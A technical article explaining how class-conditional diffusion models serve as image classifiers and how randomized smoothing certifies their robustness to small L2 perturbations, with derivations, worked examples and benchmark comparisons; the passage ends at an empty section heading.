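# Diffusion models used directly as certifiably robust classifiers

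## Background: certified radii, randomized smoothing and diffusion models

A diffusion classifier is an image classifier made from a diffusion model, a neural network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. If the network accepts a class label alongside the noisy picture, it can classify images without a separately trained classifier. It removes noise under each possible label, and the label with the smallest error is the prediction. In experiments, these classifiers hold up unusually well against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) added a proof in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*. For each image, they compute a certified radius, which is a distance within which no change to the input can change the prediction. They obtain their larger radii with randomized smoothing, an older method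 that classifies an image by majority vote over many noisy copies of it.

### Surviving attacks and having a proof

A classifier receives an image as a list of D numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, have D = 3,072. Images in ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, have D = 150,528 at the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels. An adversarial perturbation is a list δ of D numbers that an attacker adds to the image. Its L2 norm ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures its size.

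Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give a sense of scale. A perturbation of norm 1 could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels (the whole range), ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. Spread thinly, such a change is hard to see. Yet at half that norm modern classifiers often have an accuracy near zero, as Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) note in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*

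One way to measure a defence is to attack it. The experimenter searches for a harmful δ, typically by following the gradient of the classifier's loss, and counts the images that are still classified correctly. This accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because the search may miss a harmful δ that a better attack would find. Cohen and colleagues list a series of defences that looked robust until someone built a stronger attack.

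A certificate is a proof that the classifier's prediction for a particular image stays the same under every perturbation δ with a norm smaller than some R, including perturbations that no known attack would find. R is the certified radius, a lower bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. A small certified radius is weak evidence of fragility, since the classifier may be robust to larger perturbations than the proof covers.

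Before 2019, robustness proofs were hard to get for networks of useful size. According to Cohen and colleagues, exact verification methods had not scaled beyond about 100,000 activations. Methods that bound how fast a whole network's output can change gave very loose results on expressive networks. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by proving robustness for an average of the network's answers, not for the network itself.

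### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Take any classifier f, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g assigns to an image x the class that f returns most often when Gaussian noise corrupts x:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Each of the D numbers receives its own independent noise with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability of the winning class and pB that of the runner-up. Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee for this construction with tools from differential privacy, and Li and colleagues improved it. Cohen and colleagues then found the best possible one: g returns the same class for every x + δ with ‖δ‖ < R, where

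R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of the distribution lies. It equals 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The reason the formula holds is a worst-case argument. Adding δ to the image moves the centre of the noise cloud from x to x + δ. The old and new clouds overlap, so the votes of f on one of them constrain its votes on the other. Suppose the only available fact about f is that it returns class A with probability pA on the cloud around x. The f that loses the most A votes in the move is the one that assigns A to exactly those points that the move makes relatively less likely. For two Gaussians of equal width, the ratio of their densities at a point depends only on how far along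 δ the point lies. The worst f is therefore a flat cut perpendicular to δ, with class A on the side that the cloud is leaving. (This is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of hypothesis testing.) For that f, the probability of A after the move is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ),

and no other f with the same pA can do worse. By the same reasoning the runner-up can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). Class A stays ahead as long as the first expression exceeds the second, which is the condition ‖δ‖ < R.

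The certificate depends only on the vote shares of f, which may be a network of any size, a chain of two networks or a random procedure. This means f can include a diffusion model.

The radius is also the largest that can be certified from pA and pB alone. For any δ longer than R, some base classifier with the same pA and pB has a smoothed prediction that changes, so certifying a larger radius requires knowing more about f than its vote shares. For a particular f, the true radius can still be far larger than R. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier whose smoothed version gives the same answer everywhere, while the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

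A larger noise level σ increases the certified radius R for given vote shares, but noisier copies are harder to classify, so pA drops. Most experiments use σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 and report the best result at each radius.

### Estimating pA by sampling

Computing pA exactly for a neural network f is infeasible because it requires integrating the network's decisions over thousands of dimensions, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure, Certify, first classifies a small batch of noised copies (100 in their experiments) to guess the winning class. It then classifies a fresh batch of N copies (100,000) and counts how often that class comes up. The Clopper–Pearson method turns this count into a lower confidence bound on pA, which is the value of p at which a count that high or higher would have probability only α. They set α = 0.001, so for any one image, the chance that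 Certify returns a radius within which g is not robust is at most 0.1%. This uncertainty comes entirely from the sampling, since the theorem is exact.

The formula also needs an upper bound on pB, and the usual shortcut is to take one minus the lower bound on pA. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the radius collapses to

R = σ Φ⁻¹(lower bound on pA).

If the lower bound is not above one half, Certify abstains and the image counts as uncertified. The shortcut reduces the radius only slightly when all the votes for other classes go to a single runner-up, which is what Cohen and colleagues mostly observed. When those votes are spread over many classes, the shortcut can fail to certify any radius. For example, with pA = 0.45 and pB = 0.05, the full formula gives a radius of 0.76σ, and the shortcut gives none. Chen and colleagues keep the shortcut to make their figures comparable with earlier ones,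 and say that it lowers their certified robustness considerably, especially on ImageNet.

The number of samples also limits the certified radius. Even if the classifier assigns all N noisy copies to the same class, the lower bound on that class's probability is only α^(1/N), so the radius cannot exceed σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)). For α = 0.001, this limit is 2.46σ with N = 1,000, 3.20σ with N = 10,000 and 3.81σ with N = 100,000. Each tenfold increase in N, and so in computation, raises the limit by only about 0.6σ or 0.7σ. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 2 cannot be certified even with N = 100,000.

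Predicting a class takes far fewer noisy copies than certifying a radius. The companion procedure, Predict, returns the most frequent class if its lead over the runner-up is statistically significant, and otherwise abstains. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. The certificate guarantees only the class returned by g, the ideal vote over infinitely many copies. An attacker who stays inside the radius cannot change that class, but may be able to push the vote so close to a tie that Predict abstains.

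### Two smoothness statements

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) derives the same radius from the smoothness of the averaged vote. A base classifier can jump from one class to another between neighbouring points, but its average over Gaussian noise changes continuously, and the radius depends on how steep that average can be. The Lipschitz constant L of a function measures this steepness as the largest change in output per unit of change in input.

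Their first lemma gives a constant bound. If f takes values between 0 and 1, its smoothed version has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ. A radius follows at once. In the worst case the winner's share falls at rate L while the runner-up's rises at rate L, so the gap between them closes at rate 2L and

R = (pA − pB)/(2L).

The gap cannot exceed 1, so this radius cannot exceed 1/(2L), which with the printed constant is ½√(π/2)σ, or 0.63σ.

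That constant is twice as large as it needs to be. With σ = 1, the slope of the smoothed function in any direction is the average of f times s, where s is the component of the noise in that direction and has a standard normal distribution. Salman and colleagues bound this by the average of |s|, which is √(2/π). But f lies between 0 and 1, so the slope is largest when f is 1 where s is positive and 0 where s is negative. This gives half their bound, 1/√(2π) or about 0.40. Chen and colleagues work out the integral this way in an appendix. Their radius is √(π/2)σ(pA − pB), which is at most about 1.25σ. This limit for what they call the weak law of randomized smoothing depends on their sharper constant and does not follow from the lemma as first printed.

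The second lemma gives a bound that varies with the output. For any f with values between 0 and 1, Φ⁻¹(smoothed output) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. So where the smoothed output equals p, its slope is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. This limit is 0.40/σ at p = 0.5, which matches the sharp constant above, but 0.18/σ at p = 0.9 and 0.027/σ at p = 0.99. An output near 1 can therefore fall only slowly at first, whereas a constant bound uses the steepest slope everywhere.

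Moving the input by δ lowers Φ⁻¹(pA) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most the same amount. The two classes can therefore tie only if 2‖δ‖/σ is at least Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB). Solving for ‖δ‖ gives the radius of Cohen and colleagues, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), which grows without limit as pA approaches 1 and pB approaches 0.

The table compares the bounds when pB = 1 − pA, with radii in units of σ.

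| pA | Constant bound, as printed by Salman and colleagues | Constant bound, sharp constant | Bound on Φ⁻¹ of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.253 |
| 0.9 | 0.501 | 1.003 | 1.282 |
| 0.99 | 0.614 | 1.228 | 2.326 |
| 0.999 | 0.625 | 1.251 | 3.090 |

Salman and colleagues remark that their two lemmas agree when the gap between pA and pB is small. They agree almost exactly with the sharp constant, but differ by a factor of two with the printed one. The difference is larger when the gap is large, because additional confidence then greatly increases the certified radius from the second lemma but barely changes the radius from the first.

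### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually buries images in noise. In the formulation of Chen and colleagues, a clean image x_0 has noisy versions at a rising series of noise levels σ_1, σ_2, up to σ_T:

x_t = x_0 + σ_t ε, where ε ~ N(0, I).

At the highest noise level, x_T is almost pure Gaussian noise. The diffusion process corrupts data in the same way that randomized smoothing corrupts its input, which is why the two techniques can be combined. Where both appear, σ_τ denotes the noise level used for smoothing and σ_t denotes the noise levels of the diffusion process.

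The model's main network is the denoiser h(x_t, σ_t), which takes a noisy image x_t and its noise level σ_t and estimates the clean image x_0. Each training step adds noise at a chosen level to a training image and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error ‖h(x_t, σ_t) − x_0‖². When a noisy image could have come from many clean images, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is their average, so a good denoiser returns a blurred image at high noise levels.

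To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and descends through the levels. At each step it estimates the clean image and then draws a slightly less noisy x_t from a Gaussian centred on a weighted average of that estimate and the current image:

((σ_{t+1}² − σ_t²) h(x_{t+1}, σ_{t+1}) + σ_t² x_{t+1}) / σ_{t+1}².

A class-conditional model also takes a label y as input, so h(x_t, σ_t, y) is its estimate of the clean image assuming the image belongs to class y. Comparing the errors of these estimates across labels turns the model into a classifier.

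Many diffusion networks predict the noise ε instead of the clean image, but either prediction can be converted into the other. If ε̂ is the predicted noise, then x_t − σ_t ε̂ estimates the clean image, and its squared error is σ_t² times the squared error in the noise. Many models also scale down the pixel values as they add noise, so that x_t = √α_t x_0 + √(1 − α_t) ε with α_t between 0 and 1. Dividing by √α_t gives the form above with σ_t² = (1 − α_t)/α_t. With these conversions, a proof stated for one convention also applies to models that use another.

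The denoising errors also say something about probability. A conditional diffusion model defines a likelihood p(x_0|y), which measures how probable the image x_0 is under label y. Its exact value would require adding up every noisy path from x_T down to x_0. Modellers work instead with the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, a computable quantity that never exceeds the log-likelihood:

log p(x_0|y) ≥ C − Σ_t w_t E_ε ‖h(x_{t+1}, σ_{t+1}, y) − x_0‖², with w_t = (σ_{t+1} − σ_t)/σ_{t+1}³.

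E_ε is the average over noise draws. The weighted sum is the diffusion loss, so the ELBO equals a constant minus the diffusion loss.

The weight comes from comparing two Gaussians at each step. One is the distribution of x_t given x_{t+1} and the true clean image, which Bayes' theorem supplies exactly. The other is the distribution from which the model draws x_t. Their variances are equal, σ_t²(σ_{t+1}² − σ_t²)/σ_{t+1}², and their means are the same weighted average, with x_0 in one and the network's estimate in the other. The ELBO penalises each step by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. For Gaussians of equal variance this is the squared distance between the means divided by twice the variance, and it simplifies to

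½ (1/σ_t² − 1/σ_{t+1}²) ‖h(x_{t+1}, σ_{t+1}, y) − x_0‖².

As neighbouring noise levels get closer together, the factor in front approaches the familiar weight (σ_{t+1} − σ_t)/σ_{t+1}³.

The published derivation is looser than the formula suggests. Chen and colleagues derive the error at x_{t+1} but print it at x_t in their statement of the ELBO, which makes no difference in the limit. They also include the term for the final step from x_1 to the clean image in C, although that term depends on the network and the label.

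The cube in the denominator makes the weight vary greatly with noise level. With equally spaced levels, an error at noise level 0.1 counts a thousand times as much as an equal error at noise level 1. If the error is measured in the predicted noise instead, the weight is (σ_{t+1} − σ_t)/σ_{t+1}, which varies less.

### Why ordinary classifiers vote badly on noised images

Randomized smoothing can use any base classifier, but it gives useful certificates only if that classifier recognises noised images. An ordinary classifier, trained only on clean photographs, does not, because noised images lie far from every natural photograph. In D dimensions, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has a typical norm of about σ√D. For σ = 0.25, that is 14 on CIFAR-10 and 97 on full-size ImageNet, while the perturbations that smoothing certifies against at this noise level have norms below 1. The theorem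 still applies to an ordinary classifier, but its votes scatter across classes, so pA is low, Certify abstains or returns a small radius, and the majority vote may well be wrong.

Cohen and colleagues, following Lecuyer and colleagues, trained the base classifier on images with Gaussian noise of the same σ used for smoothing. Salman and colleagues trained on adversarial examples aimed at the smoothed classifier, which substantially raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Neither approach can use an existing classifier without retraining, and both groups trained separate networks for different noise levels.

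*Denoised Smoothing* (2020), by Salman and co-authors, proposed denoise-then-classify, which leaves the classifier unchanged. A denoiser removes the noise from each copy, and an ordinary pretrained classifier labels the result. The smoothing theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier f, so the denoiser and classifier can together serve as f and the certificate remains valid, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) restates. The 2020 version needed a custom-trained denoiser. Its certified accuracy came close to that of noise-trained classifiers when the denoiser's training could use the classifier's internals, but fell short when the classifier was a black box.

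Carlini and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with an off-the-shelf diffusion model. They find the timestep at which the model's noise matches the smoothing noise by solving (1 − α_t)/α_t = σ², rescale the noised copy by √α_t, run the denoiser once and give the output to a strong pretrained classifier. A single pass produces a blurrier image than full step-by-step denoising, but classifiers were more accurate on it. They suggest that the first pass already has all the available information about the image, and that every later step adds fresh noise, which can only destroy some of that information. A single pass also takes hundreds of times less compute, which is important because each certificate requires thousands of votes.

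Chen and colleagues object that the scheme's accuracy largely depends on the second network, a separate classifier that must label denoised images although it was trained on real ones. A diffusion classifier doesn't need a second network, but in its original form it also expects a clean image, so it must be modified before it can serve as a base classifier.

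## Turning denoising error into a class prediction

Classification needs the reverse of the model's likelihood p(x|y), namely p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image. Bayes' theorem supplies it:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ_k p(x|k) p(k).

Here p(y) is the prior, the probability of a label before the image is taken into account. The diffusion classifier gives each of the K classes the same prior, 1/K, so the priors cancel and the best label is the one under which the image is most probable. This makes it a generative classifier, one that relies on a model of the images themselves. A discriminative classifier, such as an ordinary image-recognition network, learns p(y|x) directly.

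### The algorithm

The classifier uses the ELBO in place of the log-likelihood, so comparing labels means comparing diffusion losses. For an image x_0 the steps are:

1. Pick a noise level σ_t, draw Gaussian noise ε and form the noisy image x_t = x_0 + σ_t ε.
2. Run the denoiser on x_t once under every label y. This gives K estimates h(x_t, σ_t, y) of the clean image.
3. Measure the squared error ‖h(x_t, σ_t, y) − x_0‖² of each estimate and multiply it by the weight w_t for that noise level.
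4. Repeat at other noise levels and add up the weighted errors for each label. The total is the diffusion loss ℓ(y).
5. Use −ℓ(y) as the logit (the unnormalised log-probability) of label y, and turn the logits into probabilities: p(y|x_0) ≈ exp(−ℓ(y)) / Σ_k exp(−ℓ(k)).

The prediction is the label with the smallest loss.

The label affects the denoiser's estimate because noise hides part of the image. Given a noisy photograph of a dog and the label "cat", a good denoiser returns an average of the cat pictures that fit what is still visible. This average is usually further from the original than the average it would return for the label "dog". The label hardly changes the estimate when there is very little noise, because the picture is already clear. With very heavy noise, the estimate is close to an average over the whole class, which resembles no particular image. In *Your Diffusion Model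 is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023), Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues classified photographs of pet breeds using one noise level at a time, and accuracy peaked near the middle of the model's 1,000 timesteps. With more evaluations per image, however, evenly spaced timesteps did better than the middle ones alone.

A label can be a class number or, for a text-to-image model, a caption containing the class name. Li and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model that works on a compressed version of the image, which a separate encoder produces. Its errors, and any likelihood derived from them, therefore apply to the compressed version, not the pixels.

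Chen and colleagues divide the loss by DT, the number of pixel values times the number of noise levels, before exponentiating it, and then equate the result with p(x_0|y). The division preserves the ranking of the labels but changes their probabilities. Dividing by D = 3,072 alone shrinks a log-likelihood difference of 100 between two classes to 0.033, and lowers the probability of the more likely class from almost 1 to 0.508. Their formula therefore gives much flatter probabilities than Bayes' theorem does, even if every ELBO is exact.

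### A one-dimensional example

Suppose an "image" is a single number and there are two classes, both Gaussian with standard deviation s = 0.5. One has mean μ = +1 and the other μ = −1. The input is x = 0.4, and its noisy version is x_t = x + σε. For Gaussian classes the ideal denoiser has a simple formula:

h = (s² x_t + σ² μ) / (s² + σ²).

This is a weighted average of the noisy input and the class mean, with more weight on the mean as the noise grows. Subtracting x gives the error,

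h − x = (s²σε + σ²(μ − x)) / (s² + σ²).

Since ε has mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared error is

(s⁴σ² + σ⁴(μ − x)²) / (s² + σ²)².

The first term in the numerator is the same for both labels, so only the second can separate them. The squared distance from x to the mean is 0.36 for the class at +1 and 1.96 for the class at −1, a difference of 1.6. At noise level σ, the error under the label −1 is therefore larger by 1.6σ⁴/(s² + σ²)². Multiplying by the weight 1/σ³ and integrating over all noise levels gives the difference in diffusion loss:

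∫₀^∞ 1.6σ/(s² + σ²)² dσ = 1.6 × 1/(2s²) = 3.2.

The true log-likelihood ratio of the two Gaussians is ((x + 1)² − (x − 1)²)/(2s²) = 1.6/0.5, which is also 3.2. The probability of the class at +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−3.2)), or about 0.96.

| σ | Error under +1 | Error under −1 | Difference | Difference × 1/σ³ | Share of the 3.2 from levels below σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0098 | 0.0121 | 0.0024 | 2.37 | 4% |
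| 0.5 | 0.153 | 0.553 | 0.400 | 3.20 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.270 | 1.294 | 1.024 | 1.02 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.333 | 1.750 | 1.417 | 0.18 | 94% |

The middle noise levels contribute most. At low noise the weight is very large, but the difference between the errors shrinks faster than the weight grows. The shared first term grows so quickly as σ approaches zero that each label's own loss is infinite, and only the difference between the losses is finite.

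In this example, any positive weights give the same prediction because the difference has the same sign at every noise level. The weights do affect the probability. Replacing 1/σ³ with 1/σ² gives an integral of 2.51 and a probability of 0.925. For real images, the sign can vary across noise levels, so the weights can also change the predicted label.

### The gap between the ELBO and the likelihood

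The exact match does not require Gaussian classes. Kong, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Diffusion*, prove that for any distribution of images the errors of the ideal denoiser determine the log-likelihood. Their formula integrates the average squared error at x over the signal-to-noise ratio γ:

−log p(x) = ½ ∫₀^∞ error(x, γ) dγ + terms that do not depend on x.

With γ = 1/σ², half the integral over γ turns into an integral over σ with weight 1/σ³. For two labels a and b the extra terms cancel, which leaves

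log p(x|a) − log p(x|b) = ∫₀^∞ (error_b(x, σ) − error_a(x, σ)) / σ³ dσ.

This identity and Bayes' theorem are the exact parts of the method. The uniform prior is also exact when the classes are equally common, as in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. For other data, adding log p(y) to each logit corrects the prior.

The main approximation arises because the network is not the ideal denoiser. Its ELBO lies below its log-likelihood by a gap that varies with the image and the label. This gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of noisy versions of the image that the diffusion process produces and the one that the model's reverse process implies. Because the gap varies with the label, the ELBO may rank the labels differently from the log-likelihood. For example, if the log-likelihoods under two labels are −100 and −102, with gaps of 5 and 1, the ELBOs are −105 and −103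 and the classifier picks the less likely label.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, state the Bayes step as a theorem that holds when the gap tends to zero for every label. A weaker condition would be enough, since a gap of equal size under every label cancels in the final probabilities. They concede that some gap is inevitable and rely on experiments to show that the approximation works. On adversarial images, they found that the trained network's loss was much larger than an optimal network's, which they attribute to either the gap or inaccurate density estimates.

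Their optimal network is defined for a finite collection of images. It estimates the clean image as a weighted average of the stored images of the given class, with most of the weight on those nearest to the noisy input. The classifier is then a soft version of nearest-neighbour classification, favouring the class whose stored images lie closest to the input. The collection in their analysis includes the test images with their correct labels. A network that perfectly fitted only its training images would compare distances to those images in the same way, so good accuracy on new images depends on how the network falls short of that optimum.

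The prediction also relies on two smaller approximations. Implementations evaluate the loss at a limited number of noise levels, often with one noise draw at each, so ℓ(y) is an estimate. Li and colleagues also drop the ELBO's label-dependent term for the final step to the clean image, arguing that it is typically small. In the Gaussian example with an ideal denoiser, noise levels below 0.01 contribute only 0.04% of the log-likelihood ratio, which supports their claim.

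### How much the weights matter

The weights that the ELBO prescribes work badly on real images. Chen and colleagues tested six weightings on 512 CIFAR-10 images with EDM, a diffusion model by Karras and colleagues. EDM's training weight is the product of two factors. The first is an explicit loss factor, (σ² + σ_d²)/(σ²σ_d²), where σ_d is a constant. The second is a normal density in log σ, which reflects how often each noise level is sampled in training.

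| Weight on the squared error of the clean-image estimate | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| EDM training weight (both factors) | 94.92% |
| Density of noise levels only | 93.75% |
| 1/σ | 90.23% |
| Explicit loss factor only | 88.67% |
| Uniform | 85.76% |
| Weight from the ELBO | 44.53% |

The top two results differ by six images, which is within the sampling error, but the 50-point difference between the training weight and the ELBO weight is far outside it. Chen and colleagues conclude that, for clean images, the classifier should use the same weights that were used in the model's training.

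A likely reason for the failure is that the ELBO weight grows a thousandfold with each tenfold drop in σ. The training weight in the table grows by a factor of only 2.6 between σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.01, based on the EDM constants listed in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation* (Kingma and Gao, 2023). A large weight at low noise does no harm in the Gaussian example because the two labels' errors become equal, but a trained network has small, accidental differences between labels that do not vanish.

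A rough calculation shows how much such differences can matter. At low noise, the squared error of an image is at most about Dσ². Suppose the error is close to this value and, between σ = 0.002 and σ = 0.1, is 0.1% higher under the right label than under a wrong one. With weight 1/σ³, the right label's log-likelihood is then lower than the wrong label's by 0.001 × 3,072 × ln 50, or about 12 units. In the Gaussian example, a difference of 3.2 was enough for 96% confidence.

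Some of the loss of accuracy may also come from the discretisation. The ablation gives the ELBO weight as (σ_{t+1} − σ_t)/σ_t³, whereas the main text has σ_{t+1}³ in the denominator. The two agree for closely spaced levels. But between a level Δ and the next level 2Δ, the exact ELBO factor is 0.375/Δ², while the ablation's weight is 1/Δ². The ablation's version therefore weights the lowest levels even more heavily than the ELBO does.

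The label "training weight" is slightly imprecise too. EDM draws log σ from a normal distribution during training, so matching its weighting exactly on levels spaced equally in σ would require another factor of 1/σ. The weight would then grow by a factor of 26 as σ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, which is still far less than 1,000.

The choice of weights also affects accuracy in other models, but results from these models don't confirm that the training weights are always best. Li and colleagues built a classifier from DiT, a diffusion model for ImageNet, and tested it on 10,000 validation images. Weighting the noise-prediction error uniformly, as in DiT's training, gave 77.5% accuracy at a resolution of 256 pixels and 79.1% at 512. Using the variational bound instead gave 71.6% and 74.0%.

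*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Clark and Jaini, 2023) reports the opposite order on Caltech101, a set of about 100 object classes. With Google's text-to-image model Imagen, accuracy was 62.0% with the ELBO weights and 56.1% with the training weights. With Stable Diffusion, it was 71.9% and 71.4%. A hand-designed weighting that puts less emphasis on the lowest noise levels beat both, reaching 68.9% with Imagen and 73.0% with Stable Diffusion. Imagen classifies poorly at very low noise, and Clark and Jaini suspect this is because it works on pixels rather than a compressed image. The CIFAR-10 model also works on pixels, which is consistent with its sharp drop in accuracy under the ELBO weights.

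Researchers still choose noise levels by task. The experiments in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) use 50 timesteps spaced evenly over the whole range, except for attribute recognition, which uses only timesteps 800 to 999, the noisiest fifth.

### Whether the score is a likelihood

With the weights that work best on CIFAR-10, the classifier no longer compares lower bounds on log p(x_0|y), and what it compares instead depends on how the weights change with the noise level. Kingma and Gao divide each weight by the one that the ELBO prescribes. If this ratio never falls as the noise increases, the weighted loss equals, up to a constant, an average of negative ELBOs for copies of the image at different noise levels. The clean image typically has a very small share in this average, so the score still reflects likelihood, but mostly that of noisier images.

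EDM's training weight does not satisfy the condition, because the ratio, computed from Kingma and Gao's formula, rises until σ is about 5 and then falls. Up to that point, the score is an average of the kind they describe. At higher noise levels, ELBOs enter with a negative sign, so explaining extremely noisy copies well lowers a label's score. Little of the image survives at those levels, so the practical effect may be small, but the theorem no longer applies.

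Uniform weights and 1/σ weights satisfy the condition when the noise levels are equally spaced in σ. With these weights, the classifier labeled 85.76% and 90.23% of the images correctly, fewer than with the weight that violates the condition. A closer link to likelihood therefore does not by itself make a better classifier. Bayes' theorem explains why comparing denoising errors is sensible, but the evidence for the method's accuracy comes from experiments.

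### Origins

An early classifier of this family computed a likelihood rather than a bound. In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) trained one diffusion model on CIFAR-10 with the label as an extra input, after separate models for each class had trained unstably and overfitted. They chose a training objective that maximises likelihood. To score a label, they solved a differential equation that carries the image to pure noise along a smooth path. Tracking how the path stretches or compresses the space around it gives the log-likelihood.

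The 2021 classifier reached 95.04% accuracy, compared with 95.42% for a similar discriminative network and 92.90% for the best earlier generative classifier in the same comparison. Likelihood can therefore classify well when the model is trained for it, and the 44.53% accuracy with the ELBO weights seems to come more from a mismatch with EDM's training than from a flaw in the Bayesian argument. The comparison with EDM is loose, because the networks and the way of computing the score also differ. The 2021 classifier failed completely under adversarial attack.

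In 2023, three groups adopted the less computationally intensive method of comparing denoising errors. Li and colleagues used text-to-image models for zero-shot classification, which means recognising classes without labelled training examples for the task, as did Clark and Jaini. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, which first appeared that year, Chen and colleagues applied the method to adversarial robustness. They report 93.55% accuracy on 512 clean CIFAR-10 images, the same images they later used to compare weights.

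### Accuracy and failures compared with discriminative classifiers

On ordinary test images, diffusion classifiers come close to discriminative networks trained on the same data, but seldom beat the best of them. Li and colleagues obtained 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.7% for ResNet-101, a standard convolutional network, and 81.2% for the best vision transformer in their comparison. Their diffusion model was trained with mirroring as the only data augmentation, while typical classifiers use several stronger forms.

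Zero-shot diffusion classifiers are further behind discriminative models. Stable Diffusion reached 61.4% accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet images, compared with 76.8% for OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. The two models had different training data, so this is only a rough comparison.

The case for generative classifiers is stronger when test images differ systematically from training images. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained diffusion classifiers and discriminative networks from scratch on four image benchmarks with such differences. In Waterbirds, for example, the background usually matches the type of bird, and the hard cases are birds on the wrong background. The table compares the diffusion classifiers' accuracy with the best result from any of the discriminative methods, both on ordinary test images and on the shifted or hardest group.

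| Benchmark | Ordinary: diffusion | Ordinary: best discriminative | Shifted: diffusion | Shifted: best discriminative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds and backgrounds) | 96.8% | 90.8% | 79.4% | 32.9% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 91.2% | 94.1% | 69.4% | 68.9% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides, new hospital) | 98.3% | 95.2% | 90.8% | 78.3% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 62.8% | 52.1% | 35.8% | 31.8% |

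The experimenters attribute the generative models' advantage to the training signal. A discriminative network can fit most training images with a shortcut, such as the background behind a bird. Its loss on those images is then nearly flat and provides little signal for learning anything else. A generative model must account for the whole image, so it has to learn the bird as well as the background. The comparison is fair because all the networks started from random weights and the experimenters tuned them only on ordinary accuracy. The advantage ranges from 46 points on Waterbirds to half a point on CelebA.

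Earlier tests on other kinds of shift gave mixed results. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies, the 2023 classifier of Li and colleagues scored 30.2%, and the best discriminative network scored 20.8%. They note that the images may favour a generative classifier because a discriminative one was used to select them. The classifier had no such advantage on two other shifted versions of ImageNet. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the classifier of Zimmermann and colleagues reached 76.24% accuracy, against 74.42% for the discriminative baseline. Without the noise corruptions, which resemble the training of a diffusion model, the baseline led by 80.21% to 75.71%.

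Diffusion classifiers can fail when the denoiser can do its job without the label. Imagen's second network, which sharpens a small picture into a larger one, reached only 16.1% accuracy as a classifier on ImageNet because the caption adds almost nothing to what the small picture already provides. Text-to-image models also do poorly on images unlike their training data. When Clark and Jaini shrank ImageNet photographs before giving them to Stable Diffusion, accuracy fell from 61.9% to 34.6% at 64 pixels and to 15.5% at 32. According to *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026), Stable Diffusion is also a poor zero-shot classifier of facial expressions, since its captions were not written to describe facial behaviour.

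Another weakness is that the loss adds up errors over the whole image, including parts unrelated to the class. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes a variant called MDC that uses the model's attention maps to put more weight on errors in the foreground, which are more informative about the class. Clark and Jaini observed a related mistake in scenes with two objects. When Imagen was used to identify the colour of one object, it often selected the caption with the colour of the larger one, probably because that colour helps to denoise a larger area.

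Some researchers use generative models whose likelihood is easier to compute. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) builds a classifier from an autoregressive image model, which generates a picture in a fixed sequence and assigns a probability to each part given the earlier ones. Multiplying these probabilities gives the picture's likelihood without an ELBO.

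A diffusion classifier's probabilities are less reliable than its ranking of labels. Clark and Jaini found that exponentiating the average errors gave poorly calibrated probabilities, which did not match the share of predictions that were correct. They attribute this to noisy estimates of the loss. The number of network evaluations needed to rule out all the other classes was a better measure of confidence.

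## A certificate from the classifier's own smoothness

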